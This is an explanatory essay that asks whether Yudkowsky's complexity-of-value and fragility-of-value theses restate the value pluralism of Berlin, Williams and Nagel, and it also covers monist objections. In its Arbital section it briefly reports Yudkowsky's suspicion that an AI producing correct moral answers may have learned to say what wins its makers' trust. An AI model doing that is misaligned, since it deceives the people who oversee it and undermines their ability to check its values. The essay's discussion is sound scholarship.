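# Complexity of Value and Value Pluralism: Is the AI Alignment Thesis a Restatement of Berlin, Williams and Nagel?

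## What does the complexity-of-value thesis claim?

Complexity of value is the thesis that no short description or simple rule captures what humans value. It belongs to the literature on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want. Its main author is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and essayist who has argued since 2007 that no simple goal would lead a powerful AI to produce a good future. Decades earlier, the philosophers Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel had argued that human values are many, conflict with one another, and do not reduce to a single value. The dispute is over whether Yudkowsky restated their position in the language of computer science or made a new point by tying it to machines that pursue goals.

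Writers on AI still rely on the thesis, including some who reject the conclusions Yudkowsky draws from it. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, cites it for the view that values are too complex, ambiguous and context-dependent to program explicitly, then argues that today's language models have no goals of their own and so pose no risk of takeover. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, credit Yudkowsky with a companion claim, fragility of value. In their wording, if someone modifies an accurate description of human values and optimizes the world for the modified version, the resulting world will not be valuable by the original standard.

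### Utility functions and description length

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome one number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. An agent that maximizes a utility function looks for the outcome with the highest number and gives no weight to anything the function omits. Eckersley points out in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that most machine learning systems define their goals with a utility function or some equivalent, such as a reward function or a loss function. Specification means setting that goal, which a designer can do by writing a formula or by training the system on examples of human judgment.

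Even a small choice is hard to reduce to a formula. In Heylighen's shopping example, a buyer cares about sustainability, safety, elegance, price, reliability, bulk and perhaps supporting the seller, and thinks of more criteria on reflection. If the buyer stopped at 24 criteria, someone would still have to put a number on elegance, decide whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times, and work out whether the criteria can be added together or interact in a more complicated way.

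Yudkowsky measures this complexity by description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which computer scientists define as the size of the shortest program that produces something. A 1,000-character string that repeats "AB" five hundred times has a short description length because a one-line program can print it. A record of 1,000 coin flips almost certainly can't be reproduced by a program much shorter than the record itself, because there is no pattern for the program to use. The first thousand digits of pi look as patternless as the coin flips, but a short program can compute them, so something can look complex and still have a short description length.

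*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) sets out a standard theorem that switching to another programming language changes a string's description length by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the string. The measure is therefore not an artefact of notation, at least for long strings. But no general method can compute the description length of an arbitrary string, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in Plus magazine's *Information is complexity*. Since nobody can compute how complex human values are, the case for the thesis has to be indirect, and Yudkowsky made most of it through stories.

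### The burning building

In the best known of these stories, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a person in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The person owns an Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. The device is not an AI. It has no mind and can't take instructions in English, but it has scanners and can match patterns. The owner therefore holds up a photograph of the mother, has the device pick out her body, and sets it to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building.

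The gas main explodes and throws the mother's shattered body high into the air, rapidly increasing her distance from the centre of the building. The device also has an Emergency Regret Button and steers away from any future in which the owner presses it, but a burning beam crushes the owner before they can press it.

The obvious repair is to penalize futures in which the building's materials scatter, but in the next version of the story the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky argues that "get my mother out of the building" sounds safe only because a human rescuer never considers the plans that humans find horrible. The owner rejects the explosion by looking ahead and seeing her dead, not by consulting a stored sentence about blowing up buildings with one's mother inside. Writing such verdicts into the device one at a time would require a giant table of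 judgments on every possible path through time.

Adding "alive" to the wish would not complete it, because the wisher also cares about the mother's health and state of mind. Being carried out by a purple monster would be worse for her than being rescued by a fireman, but better than dying. The wisher would accept the family dog's death to save her, but would prefer to avoid it. It is harder to decide whether saving her would justify a convicted murderer's death or the loss of every copy of Bach's Little Fugue in G Minor. Yudkowsky grants that because the brain is finite, some finite description covers all the judgments a person would make. But that description need not be small, and he concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A genie that shared all the wisher's values would be safe, and it would hardly need to hear the wish.

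The story is limited evidence for the thesis because it shows only one crude proxy objective failing, followed by one patch, which leaves open whether a cleverer short wish would have worked. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky corrected readers who had taken the essay as a prediction that advanced AI would be unable to understand human values. He wrote that the point concerns the complexity of what an AI would have to want. On this reading, a language model that can explain why nobody should blow up the building does not refute the claim, because understanding what people value is different from pursuing it.

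*Fake Utility Functions* (2007), which Yudkowsky published twelve days after the wishes essay, is about the recurring proposal of a single principle that supposedly suffices for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. His example is someone who wants the AI to maximize complexity. Challenged about a mother's love for her children, this person answers that the AI will notice how complex the parent-child relation is and encourage it. Yudkowsky replies that an AI searching for complexity would not stop at parents and children, but would ask whether anything else was more complex. He also argues that someone who valued only complexity would care about a mother's love only because it raises complexity, and only as long as it does. The proposer instead recommends complexity because it leads to mothers loving their children, which means that the proposer valued the love all along.

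That second reply gives a usable test for any proposed reduction of many values to one. The test works against people who hold a principle for its pleasant consequences, but not against a philosopher who accepts the unpleasant ones too. Yudkowsky's broader claim is that a utility function need not be simple, and that nobody should expect to compress human morality into a simple one any more than to compress a large computer file into 10 bits.

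### A thousand shards of desire

Yudkowsky uses evolutionary psychology to explain why human values are so numerous. Natural selection favours whatever increases an organism's inclusive genetic fitness, which is its success in spreading its genes, including through its relatives. But selection did not produce animals that wanted fitness itself and worked out how to achieve it. As Yudkowsky observes in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), no human had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. People enjoy sex whether or not it will lead to children, and they have invented condoms that prevent conception.

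Selection instead produced many separate drives, each of which had tended to help ancestors reproduce. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia entry from the website where much of this discussion took place, argues that selection pressures turned into psychological drives that now operate without reference to those pressures, so there is no reason to expect the things people value for their own sake to reduce to one thing or to each other. In *Fake Utility Functions* Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire". A mother's love for her daughter, for example, is not a means to something else and does not depend on moral philosophy.

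Heylighen gives a similar account in different terms. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, its sense of taste eliminates a bad choice that poison would otherwise have eliminated by killing the animal. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms vicarious selectors. They are internal substitutes for natural selection, and organisms have whole hierarchies of them.

The evolutionary argument explains well why humans have many motives, but it explains less about value in the moral sense. A hedonist can accept all of it and still maintain that only pleasure matters and that the other drives are merely inherited. The LessWrong Wiki concedes that it is coherent to hold that only some human values are morally relevant and that those few fit under a manageable principle. Yudkowsky himself presents the complexity of human morality as a known descriptive fact about human beings. That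 may be enough for the practical problem of AI, if people would in fact hate a world that served one of their drives and ignored the others.

### Boredom and the missing value

The 2007 essays already hinted that a nearly complete list of values might still lead to a bad future. An AI that wanted for people everything they want for themselves, except control over their own lives, would build a smothering dystopia like the one in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands". Yudkowsky made this the main subject of *Value is Fragile* (2009), whose central claim is that a future without detailed, reliable inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth".

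His leading example is boredom, the human desire not to do the same thing over and over. A mind with almost the whole specification of human value, missing only boredom, would find the single best experience and replay it forever, because its utility function would assign the billionth repetition no less value than the first.

One objection is that any intelligent agent would get bored, because exploring is useful. Yudkowsky answers with the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, a standard AI problem in which an agent must divide its time between trying new options and using the best one it has found. He argues that most possible maximizers would explore only as much as efficiency required and then use the best option indefinitely. In his view, the human desire for continual novelty for its own sake is an accident of our species' history. A commenter under a LessWrong post announcing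 Yudkowsky's later paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, replied that exploring how to expand through a galaxy would take an enormously long time, so an agent with purely instrumental boredom need not settle into repetition soon. That may well be right about the timing, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to value variety once it has finished exploring.

Boredom, the single missing item, is also harder to specify than it sounds and needs a long description of its own. Nobody wants to become bored with breathing or thinking. People do want to become bored with the same level of the same video game, and changing the shade of a few pixels should not make it count as a new game, according to a summary reposted by MinibearRex (2013) in a rerun of *In Praise of Boredom*.

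*Value is Fragile* has two more cases of the same type. One is a mind that knows which feelings humans enjoy but has lost the idea that those feelings should be about something, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends while doing neither. The other is a mind that makes real discoveries with nobody conscious there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this is possible. He claims that more than one possible single loss would destroy all value, not that every single loss would, a qualification that people who quote the title tend to drop. Naming a value that the future could do without therefore does not refute him.

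*Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, a 2011 conference paper, brought Yudkowsky's argument to an academic audience. It addresses people who meet the problem of building a safe superintelligence and immediately propose a simple solution. Yudkowsky holds that the problem is solvable, though not simply, and that the sensible strategy is for an AI to learn human values in detail and inherit from them, with reflection and correction built on top. One proposal he had in mind was Bill Hibbard's, that AI should maximize human happiness. As Heylighen recounts, Yudkowsky asked what such an AI would count as happiness. If it counted smiles, the easiest way to score would be to fill the universe with molecule-sized smiley faces.

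Some readers thought this unfair. A commenter on the announcement of the paper's longer version quoted one complaint, that nobody seriously believed trivial goals would be enough and that even Hibbard had meant something complex by "happy". This is plausible as an account of what Hibbard meant, but it also supports most of Yudkowsky's argument, since the complexity Hibbard had in mind would still have to get into the machine somehow.

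### Three sub-propositions

Yudkowsky's fullest statement of the thesis is *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia entry on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas in alignment. According to GreaterWrong's copy, he last edited it in April 2016. The entry presupposes the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. Orthogonality implies only that a highly intelligent AI might have making paperclips as its only goal. If goodness were as easy to encode as that goal, a careful designer would have little to worry about. Complexity of value is the further claim that goodness takes a great deal of encoding.

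To make this plausible, Yudkowsky uses the American moral philosopher William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, things that people value for their own sake. It includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure, happiness, knowledge, wisdom, beauty, aesthetic experience, virtue, love, friendship and cooperation. It also includes a just distribution of goods, harmony in one's life, power and achievement, self-expression, freedom, peace, security, adventure, novelty and a good reputation.

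Yudkowsky uses Frankena's list to show that its items do not reduce to each other. People often object that freedom, for example, is only a means to happiness. Yudkowsky replies by looking for a third option. An AI that can make only small changes might well give people a bit more freedom to make them a bit happier. A very powerful AI that cares only about happiness would skip freedom and manufacture brains set to maximum happiness, because freedom serves happiness only while better means are out of reach. He adds that many of the words on the list seem to lack any simple definition that separates the valuable kind from the worthless kind. This second point matters more than it might seem to, because the list is short and would fit on a page even with definitions, if those definitions were brief and exact.

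The entry then divides the thesis into parts. One part, intrinsic complexity, is the claim that the properties people want an AI to bring about consist of many independent facts, with no simple rule generating them. Yudkowsky imagines programmers explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After correction and some labelled examples, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction, a human in a perfect simulation. When the programmers explain that relationships should be real, the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer contains something that the earlier answers did not settle.

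Incompressibility is the proposition that no ingenious principle will reduce these facts to something small. Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce them to pleasure, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber to the compression of sensory information. Yudkowsky supports the proposition with a counting argument, which he gives more fully in *Most complex things are not very compressible* (2016), but he does not prove that every such attempt must fail. There are fewer than 2^101 programs of at most 100 bits and 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, so hardly any of those strings can be printed by a program that short. It would be astonishing if a tiny program happened to print *Romeo and Juliet*. The Arbital entry applies the same reasoning to strings of 1,000 bytes and puts the odds of shrinking one to 990 bytes at less than 1 in 1,024. That is true, but the bound is much too loose. It is roughly right for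 a saving of ten bits, whereas the odds of saving ten bytes are below 1 in 10^23.

The counting argument is sound for strings picked at random. Human values are not random, however, and a simple rule can produce output that looks disordered, as the digits of pi show. Yudkowsky allows for this by explicitly excepting things that a simple algorithm specifically generated. The counting argument therefore shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who proposes a simple principle, and the evolutionary argument is needed to show why we should think no such principle was at work in the human mind.

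The last part is fragility. In the entry's example, an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, and an AI receives 950 of them. Yudkowsky claims that the AI may deliver none of the value, rather than 95 per cent of it, for instance because the missing bytes were the ones that required somebody conscious to live the happy life. The LessWrong Wiki compares this to dialling a friend's telephone number with nine of the ten digits correct, which does not reach someone who is 90 per cent like the friend. These examples illustrate the claim but do not show that human value behaves this way. Fragility is also logically distinct from the other two parts, since a long specification could degrade gradually, like a photograph that loses some pixels.

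### Facts, values and the limits of the claim

Yudkowsky puts the thesis most sharply when he contrasts value with factual reasoning. Human brains evolved to answer questions about fruit trees, snakes and rivals. People later used the same brains to work out how planets move and to arrive at general relativity, which none of their ancestors had needed to know to survive. He explains this by saying that factual reasoning has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. A mind that learns this core while solving one set of factual problems can apply it to very different ones. He argues that value has no such core, so an AI trained to behave well on problems A, B and C may behave badly on an unfamiliar problem D, because D may depend on some independent fact about what people want that was irrelevant to A, B and C. He infers that if an AI seems to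 produce correct moral answers without any apparent source, its makers should suspect that it has learned to say what wins their trust.

The entry limits the claim in several ways, most importantly by applying it only to an AI that must be complete when its makers finish it, with no further look at human beings and no later human advice. Yudkowsky's short version is that there is no "simple and non-meta solution" to the question of what an AI should prefer. Asked in the comments what "meta" meant, he listed designs that add a level of indirection: an AI that learns values from labelled data and asks about ambiguities, one that models what its users mean, or coherent extrapolated volition, his own proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. A short program that learns human values would therefore not contradict the thesis. Modern systems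 are closer to this kind of program. Cross and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's responses, as a way of giving the AI a partial encoding of human values. For such systems, the thesis implies that the examples may never determine some of the 1,000 bytes, and that leaving 50 of them ambiguous could be very bad.

A second limit concerns computing power. A very small program might in principle pick out human values by re-running the evolutionary histories of a hundred billion intelligent species until one came out similar to humanity. Yudkowsky excludes this method because it would need an unrealistic amount of computation and would create and discard vast numbers of minds that matter morally. His official truth condition is therefore that no viable and acceptable method gives a reliably knowable way to write the AI's goals compactly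 and still achieve enough of the possible value. This is a weaker claim than "human values have high Kolmogorov complexity", which ignores running time, but it is the one that matters to anyone building an AI. Yudkowsky also concedes that nobody can settle the thesis definitively without first settling what "value" refers to, which is a question in metaethics.

One reader of the entry doubted that complexity made much practical difference. Even if every human were certain that the only thing worth having was as much diamond as possible, the reader argued, people would still not be ready to commit irrevocably to one written definition of that goal. Someone replied on the same page that the degree of difficulty does matter. If simple tests could tell good outcomes from catastrophic ones in everyday tasks, an AI limited to those tasks would avoid most of the trouble. But limiting the AI to modest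 jobs does not solve the problem if it is hard even to get all the cars painted pink without tiling the galaxies with pink cars.

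## What did Berlin, Williams and Nagel mean by value pluralism?

Yudkowsky takes a side in an older dispute in moral philosophy when he argues that the goods on Frankena's list do not reduce to one another. Value monism is the view that there is only one basic value and that everything else is good through its relation to that value. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which reduce neither to one another nor to a single higher value. A hedonist is a monist who takes pleasure to be the only basic value, and so thinks friendship and knowledge matter only because of the pleasure they bring. A pluralist thinks that friendship and knowledge each matter in their own right, and that a gain in one does not simply replace a loss in the other.

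Isaiah Berlin (1909–97), an Oxford political theorist and historian of ideas, made pluralism famous. Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, and Thomas Nagel, an American one, developed it in the 1970s, but none of the three invented it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* traces the use of the name for a doctrine in ethics to two articles that the American philosopher Sterling Lamprecht published in 1920 and 1921. Lamprecht's wording is so close to Berlin's that, according to the entry, it is hard to believe he did not influence Berlin.

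### Many good things, one basic value

Almost everyone agrees that many different things are good, so pluralism has to claim more than that. Elinor Mason's *Value Pluralism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) distinguishes two kinds. Foundational pluralism, which Berlin, Williams and Nagel held, is the view that there are several values at the most basic level. Non-foundational pluralism is the view that people choose among many goods, all of which are good because of one more basic value. For example, someone might choose between painting a picture, which produces beauty, and reading a book, which produces knowledge. A theory on which beauty and knowledge are good only because they produce well-being is pluralist about that choice but monist at the most basic level. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore held a view of this kind. He recognized many kinds of good thing but thought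 that one simple property, goodness, made all of them good.

It can be hard to tell whether a theory is monist or pluralist. Someone who says that only well-being matters sounds like a monist, but "well-being" may just be a name for a bundle of health, pleasure and a sense of achievement. John Stuart Mill wrote that intellectual pleasures are better in kind than bodily ones, and readers still disagree about whether that gives him one basic value or two. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, thinks that the whole dispute probably depends on how to count values, and that philosophers have made little progress on that question.

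The way people deliberate does not settle the matter either. Mason points out that a monist can recommend thinking in terms of many separate values, because someone who constantly tries to maximize the one real value will do it badly.

Pluralism is also different from relativism. Berlin's model of a relativist was someone who says that you like your coffee black, I like mine white, and neither preference is better. Berlin thought that values were objective in the sense that they matter to human beings generally, including people who rank them differently, and that people everywhere could agree in condemning slavery and the Nazi gas chambers. The encyclopedia's entry on Berlin adds that whether values are plural and whether they are objective are separate questions, though writers on Berlin often conflate them.

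Value pluralism is also distinct from disagreement between people. A society of hedonists and ascetics would contain different opinions about value even if only one opinion were correct, and people who shared the same values could still face the conflicts that interested Berlin and Williams. Queloz (2023), in *The Dworkin–Williams debate*, quotes Williams's remark that the typical conflict is not between a party of single-minded egalitarians and a party of single-minded libertarians. One person with a generous enough range of values can find the same conflict in himself.

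### Berlin and the impossible whole

Berlin gave *Two Concepts of Liberty* as his inaugural lecture at Oxford in 1958. Most of it concerns the difference between being free from interference and being one's own master, but the case for pluralism begins in a passage about giving up freedom for other people's sake. Someone may rightly sacrifice some or all of their freedom to reduce inequality or misery, but Berlin (1969) argues that they still lose liberty by doing so. The gain in justice may compensate for the loss, "but the loss remains". He calls it a confusion of values to say that no liberty has really been lost because a higher "social" or "economic" liberty has increased, since liberty and equality are different values and more equality is not more liberty.

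So far this shows only that the two values differ and that people sometimes have to trade one for the other. Berlin made a stronger claim three decades later in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*. He argued that the idea of a perfect whole, in which all good things exist together, is "conceptually incoherent" because some of the great goods cannot coexist. He dismissed the weaker point that nobody can reach such a state as a truism. Even a society with unlimited resources and perfectly decent citizens would face this problem.

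Berlin's best known example is that total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs. This is weak evidence for pluralism, because the wolves' liberty conflicts with the lambs' liberty as well as their lives, so someone who valued only liberty would face much the same choice. The conflict between justice and mercy is better evidence. Strict justice requires that an offender receive the full punishment, mercy requires a lesser one, and no improvement in circumstances would let a judge give the same person both for the same offence. A judge who removed the conflict by deciding that true justice is always merciful would have stopped believing in strict justice. Berlin's general argument is that people could end such conflicts for good only by changing the values so much that they became different values.

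Even if values necessarily conflict, pluralism doesn't follow. Crowder, a political theorist who has written widely on Berlin, observes that a monist could admit that values conflict and still hold that one correct formula resolves every case. So Berlin also has to deny that such a formula exists. According to the entry on Berlin, he denied that there is any common measure of the relative importance of two values in the abstract, and that any value always takes priority over another. He based this on ordinary experience, in which people face choices between ends that seem equally ultimate, but he also presented it as a necessary truth about what values are. Experience of hard choices can't by itself show that nobody will ever find the formula.

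The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked the conceptual claim. He agreed that liberty conflicts with equality if liberty means freedom to do whatever one wants without interference, but he saw no reason to define it that way. He defined liberty as the part of a person's freedom that a government would be wrong to restrict. A fair tax on the rich then reduces their freedom but not their liberty, because they had no right to keep the money taxed. Queloz reconstructs Williams's answer, part of which is that people who lose a political argument still need a word for what the decision has taken from them, even when the decision was right. The winners need that word too, if they are to acknowledge the loss and keep the losers' consent.

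Dworkin's definition seems only to move the loss, since the taxed person is still less free than before. But he was right that a claim about what is conceptually possible depends on the concepts, and that a pluralist needs some argument for preferring concepts that conflict. Williams's reply is such an argument, but it rests on what citizens need from the word "liberty", a more modest basis than Berlin's talk of conceptual truth suggests.

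Berlin thought that the first public duty was to avoid extremes of suffering. Beyond this, he thought people should soften conflicts between values and look for compromises, paying close attention to the particular situation. He also thought that faith in a final harmony of values was dangerous, because people had used it to justify atrocities.

### Williams on what "incommensurable" denies

Incommensurability is the lack of a common unit in which two values can be measured, but writers on pluralism have used the word for several other claims as well. Williams (1981), in *Conflicts of Values*, starts from Berlin's view that nobody can conceive of a situation in which all conflicts of value have disappeared and no value has been lost on the way. He then distinguishes four things that someone might mean by calling values incommensurable. From weakest to strongest, they are:

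- No single currency can settle every conflict of values.
- In some conflicts, no value independent of the conflicting ones can settle the matter.
- In some conflicts, no value at all, independent or not, can rationally settle the matter.
- Nobody can ever rationally resolve any conflict of values.

A utilitarian who converts everything into units of happiness denies even the weakest claim. Someone who accepts it may still think that every conflict can be settled by some value outside it, with convenience deciding between two holidays and public safety between two road schemes. The next claim is that some conflicts can't be settled this way. One of the competing values might still decide the case, as when a person torn between justice and loyalty concludes that justice itself explains why loyalty must give way. The third claim is that, in some conflicts, none of the competing values can do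 this either. The philosopher Henry Richardson draws a similar distinction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Strong commensurability requires one common value that ranks the options in all conflicts, while weak commensurability requires only that each conflict have some value that ranks them.

Williams accepts the first three claims and rejects the fourth. Mason counts him among the philosophers who think that at least some conflicts have no rational resolution. Williams's clearest statement on the fourth claim came later, in *Pluralism and Liberalism* (Berlin and Williams 1994), a short reply to Crowder's argument that pluralism leaves choices "undetermined by reason". Berlin and Williams answer that this phrase covers two very different views. They find it obviously true that reason does not require any value to prevail over another in all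 cases, but obviously false that in each particular case nothing reasonable can be said about which value should prevail.

In their example, a reasonable person will put justice before loyalty in many situations and loyalty first in some others. Crowder seemed to think such case-by-case judgments must come down to taste, whereas a general rule, such as "justice always beats loyalty", would be rational. Berlin and Williams see no reason to believe this, since people who disagree about the cases are at least as likely to disagree about the rule. They grant that simple public rules work better for some matters, especially in public policy, but add that no mechanical procedure can determine which ones.

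This is persuasive against the idea that rules are the only form of reason, but it does less to explain how judgments of importance work. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams had called it "utterly baseless" to assume that people can weigh two considerations rationally only by means of a third that they have in common. People weigh beauty against cost, for instance, without treating either as a form of the other. The London Review of Books' review of the book replied that Williams was relying too easily on the fact that people regard their own conclusions as rational. They may be using a common measure without noticing, or be less rational than they think.

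### Regret after the right choice

Williams's other main argument starts from the regret people can feel even after choosing correctly. *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* (Blum, 2023) gives the example of a mayor who decides, after careful thought, that the town should build a highway through a forest. The mayor is right to build it, because it will relieve congestion and improve many lives, but it still seems reasonable for the mayor to regret losing the forest.

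Philosophers call this rational regret, meaning regret that is fitting and does not come from doubt about the decision. Such regret seems puzzling if monism is true. If the highway and the forest were valuable only as sources of a single good, and the highway supplied more of it, the mayor would have nothing to miss. Nobody who takes a twenty-pound note instead of a ten-pound note regrets giving up the ten pounds. Pluralists can easily explain the mayor's regret, because on their view the better option lacked what was good about the worse one.

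Williams first made a version of this point about moral obligations. When a person discovers that two of their beliefs contradict each other and decides that one is false, they normally stop holding it. But when they decide between two conflicting obligations, the one they don't act on can remain. In Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, the king sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Even if he was right to do so, it would be monstrous for him to conclude that his duty to her had never existed.

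Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, accepts that an obligation can be one side of a real conflict but objects that Williams has left out a step. If an obligation is one reason among others, and stronger reasons can defeat it, Williams still has to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that lost. People do not regret every consideration they override. Nobody who buys a good medicine regrets the money they could have saved by not buying it. Presumably the regret depends on what the defeated reason protected, such as a daughter's life, but then the importance of that thing explains the regret much more than the mere fact of a conflict does.

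### Nagel's five sources

Nagel approached pluralism through decisions. *The Fragmentation of Value* (Nagel, 1977) first appeared as a commentary on a paper about professional ethics, which is why many of its examples are medical. Its subject is the gap between "the fragmentation of value and the singleness of decision". A doctor, for example, has several kinds of reasons bearing on what to do next but can do only one thing.

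Nagel is concerned with conflicts in which a person may know all the relevant facts and probabilities and still be unable to combine the pros and cons in a single evaluation. This differs from the uncertainty of a patient who doesn't know whether chemotherapy or surgery is more likely to work. Both treatments aim at the same result, so better evidence would settle the matter. In Nagel's conflicts, the person can't even call the options equally good, since "an even balance requires comparable quantities". In the worst cases, there is decisive support for each of two incompatible actions. Choosing arbitrarily does no harm when two options are equally good, but in a true dilemma the choice matters, and the person has to act against reasons that nothing has outweighed.

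Nagel traces these conflicts to five kinds of value. The first is special obligations to particular people or institutions, such as a doctor's duty to a patient or a parent's to a child. The second is general rights, which everyone has and which limit what others may do to them. The third is utility, which covers the effects of an action on everybody's welfare. The fourth is perfectionist ends, which are achievements, such as scientific discoveries and works of art, whose worth goes beyond the benefit anyone gets from them. The fifth is a person's commitment to their own projects. Someone who has set out to climb Everest or translate Aristotle has a reason to go on that other people do not share.

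These kinds differ in logical form as well as in content. Utility and perfectionist ends give reasons to bring about certain outcomes, whoever does it. Rights, obligations and personal commitments give reasons that depend on who is acting. If only outcomes counted, a doctor who could stop two colleagues from betraying their patients by betraying one patient of their own should do so. But the doctor has an obligation to their own patient, not a duty to minimize betrayals across the hospital. Nagel explains these differences by saying that people can look at the world from several points of view, including their own, that of their relationships and that of nobody in particular. He thinks each produces real reasons, and he sees no ground for expecting one to absorb the rest.

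Nagel doubts that any strict ranking of values could correctly settle conflicts between them, because even if one value usually comes before another, a very large amount of the lower one will outweigh a very small amount of the higher. For example, a medical researcher should normally put the safety of experimental subjects ahead of the interests of future patients, but few people would forbid taking a blood sample that might lead to a cure.

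Instead he appeals to judgment, which he identifies with Aristotle's practical wisdom. It is seen over time in particular decisions, not in general principles. A person who has taken justification as far as it will go may decide, in words that Mason quotes, "without further justification, but without irrationality either".

Critics find the appeal to practical wisdom obscure. Mason warns that it can start to look like magical vision, giving answers without any account of how it reaches them. Blum poses a dilemma about a wise person who sees that one option is better than another. If it is better in some respect that covers both values, there is a common standard after all. If it is simply better, and not in any particular respect, the claim may make no sense. If the claim does make sense, because the better option has more of some general property of goodness, the pluralist has become a monist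 like Moore.

The dilemma is serious for anyone who thinks judgment works by detecting which option has more value. Nagel may not think this. He claims only that a person can decide rationally when the justifications have run out, not that wise people reliably detect a hidden ordering. He also allows for dilemmas in which the choice will seem necessarily arbitrary, which would be odd if he thought practical wisdom always found the better option. On this reading, his theory gives less guidance than readers might have hoped for.

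### What monists say

The most careful reply on the monists' behalf comes from Thomas Hurka, a Canadian philosopher who thinks there are several basic goods but that regret does not prove it. Suppose only pleasure has value, and you can give five units of it to Anna or ten to Ben. You rightly choose Ben. As Hooker (1996) explains in a commentary on Hurka's article, this differs from choosing between giving Ben five units and giving him those same five plus another five, where the larger gift includes the smaller one and there is nothing to regret. Ben's ten units do not include Anna's five, so you can reasonably wish that Anna had had them too.

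Hurka (1996) extends the argument to pleasures at different times, and to pleasures that feel different, such as eating bagels and discussing philosophy. The argument relies on a general principle about attitudes, which McIntyre (1996) calls the proportionality view. People should care about each good in proportion to its value, which means caring about the lesser good to some degree too. If it is fitting to want a lesser good before choosing, it is fitting to regret its loss a little afterwards. Regret can therefore be fitting even when the lost good is of the same kind as the chosen one, as long as the two are separate goods.

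Michael Stocker, the pluralist Hurka was mainly criticizing, answers that Hurka's monist has tacitly accepted plural values. Nobody rationally regrets having seen a film at one cinema instead of enjoying it exactly as much at another. If missing Anna's pleasure is regrettable when missing the other cinema is not, that must be because it matters morally whose pleasure it is. Stocker (1996) argues that a theory on which each person matters separately is already pluralist, even if everything it counts as good is labelled "pleasure". He adds that a theorist could make any theory look monist by naming one good and hiding all other distinctions in the rule that leads from goodness to right action.

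Hurka thinks this begs the question. He considers a theory monist if it gives a single explanation of why all good things are good, and "because it is a pleasure" explains Anna's five units and Ben's ten equally well. The disagreement is again about how to count values, a question on which Chang saw little progress. Stocker's test may be too generous, since it implies that each new person adds a new basic value.

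Mason suggests a different defence of pluralism. On a purely monist view, the person who chose Ben can feel sorry for Anna but cannot think that anything morally important has been lost overall, because the moral total is as high as it could be. Yet Williams's Agamemnon seems to have lost something morally important, not just something he happened to care about. A monist can answer that people confuse feeling sorry with feeling that something morally important has been lost. Regret is therefore weaker evidence for pluralism than Williams and Stocker supposed, because it fits pluralism well but does not rule out monism.

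Monists can also reply to cases in which no amount of one good seems to make up for the loss of another. Mill thought that no quantity of bodily pleasure could outweigh the higher pleasures, which suggests that the two don't share a scale. A monist can explain this by diminishing marginal value, the tendency of each extra helping of something to add less than the one before. Suppose the first doughnut is worth one unit, the second half a unit, the third a quarter, and so on. The total never reaches two units, so a friendship worth three units outweighs any number of doughnuts on a single scale. This explanation works only if the values shrink fast enough. If the second doughnut were worth a half, the third a third, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total would grow without limit, and enough doughnuts would outweigh any friendship.

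James Griffin, a philosopher of well-being, replied that the effect does not depend on people tiring of the lesser good. In a passage Mason quotes, he says he may want a certain amount of one thing more than any amount of another, even though he never tires of the second. Griffin explained this through informed desire, the view that what is good for people is what they would want if they understood it properly. This view seems to allow many sources of value, although it looks like a new form of monism with desire as the only source. People want all sorts of worthless things by mistake, and once the theory counts only desires that respond to something desirable in their objects, value seems to come from those desirable features, of which there are many.

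Monists also argue from simplicity. They say that, other things being equal, a theory with one basic value is better than a theory with twelve, and that it can explain why the twelve belong on the list. A pluralist who lists pleasure, knowledge and friendship has no further explanation of what makes these things values. Patricia Marino answers, in Mason's summary, that an explanation with fewer principles is no better if it is false, and that if there really are several values, the true explanation will mention several. That seems right, but simplicity can still decide between theories that explain the same judgments equally well, which is how Hurka uses it against Stocker's very long list of values. It can't show that hedonism explains the value of knowledge as well as a theory that lists knowledge as a basic value.

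### Comparison without a common unit

Another monist objection, the one that troubles pluralists most, is that if values have no common measure, it seems that nobody can compare them, so choices between them cannot be rational. Chang argues that this confuses incommensurability with incomparability. Two options are incomparable only if no positive comparison holds between them, such as one being better or both being equally good. Incommensurability is weaker, since it means only that no single unit measures both values.

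The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics. The Pythagoreans discovered that no unit fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, yet the diagonal is longer. Mathematicians later put both lengths on the scale of real numbers, so Chang does not count this as a true case of items without a common scale. But it does show that two things can be compared without a particular unit. Similarly, a person might be able to rank values first, second and third without saying by how much they differ, or might be able to state the difference only roughly.

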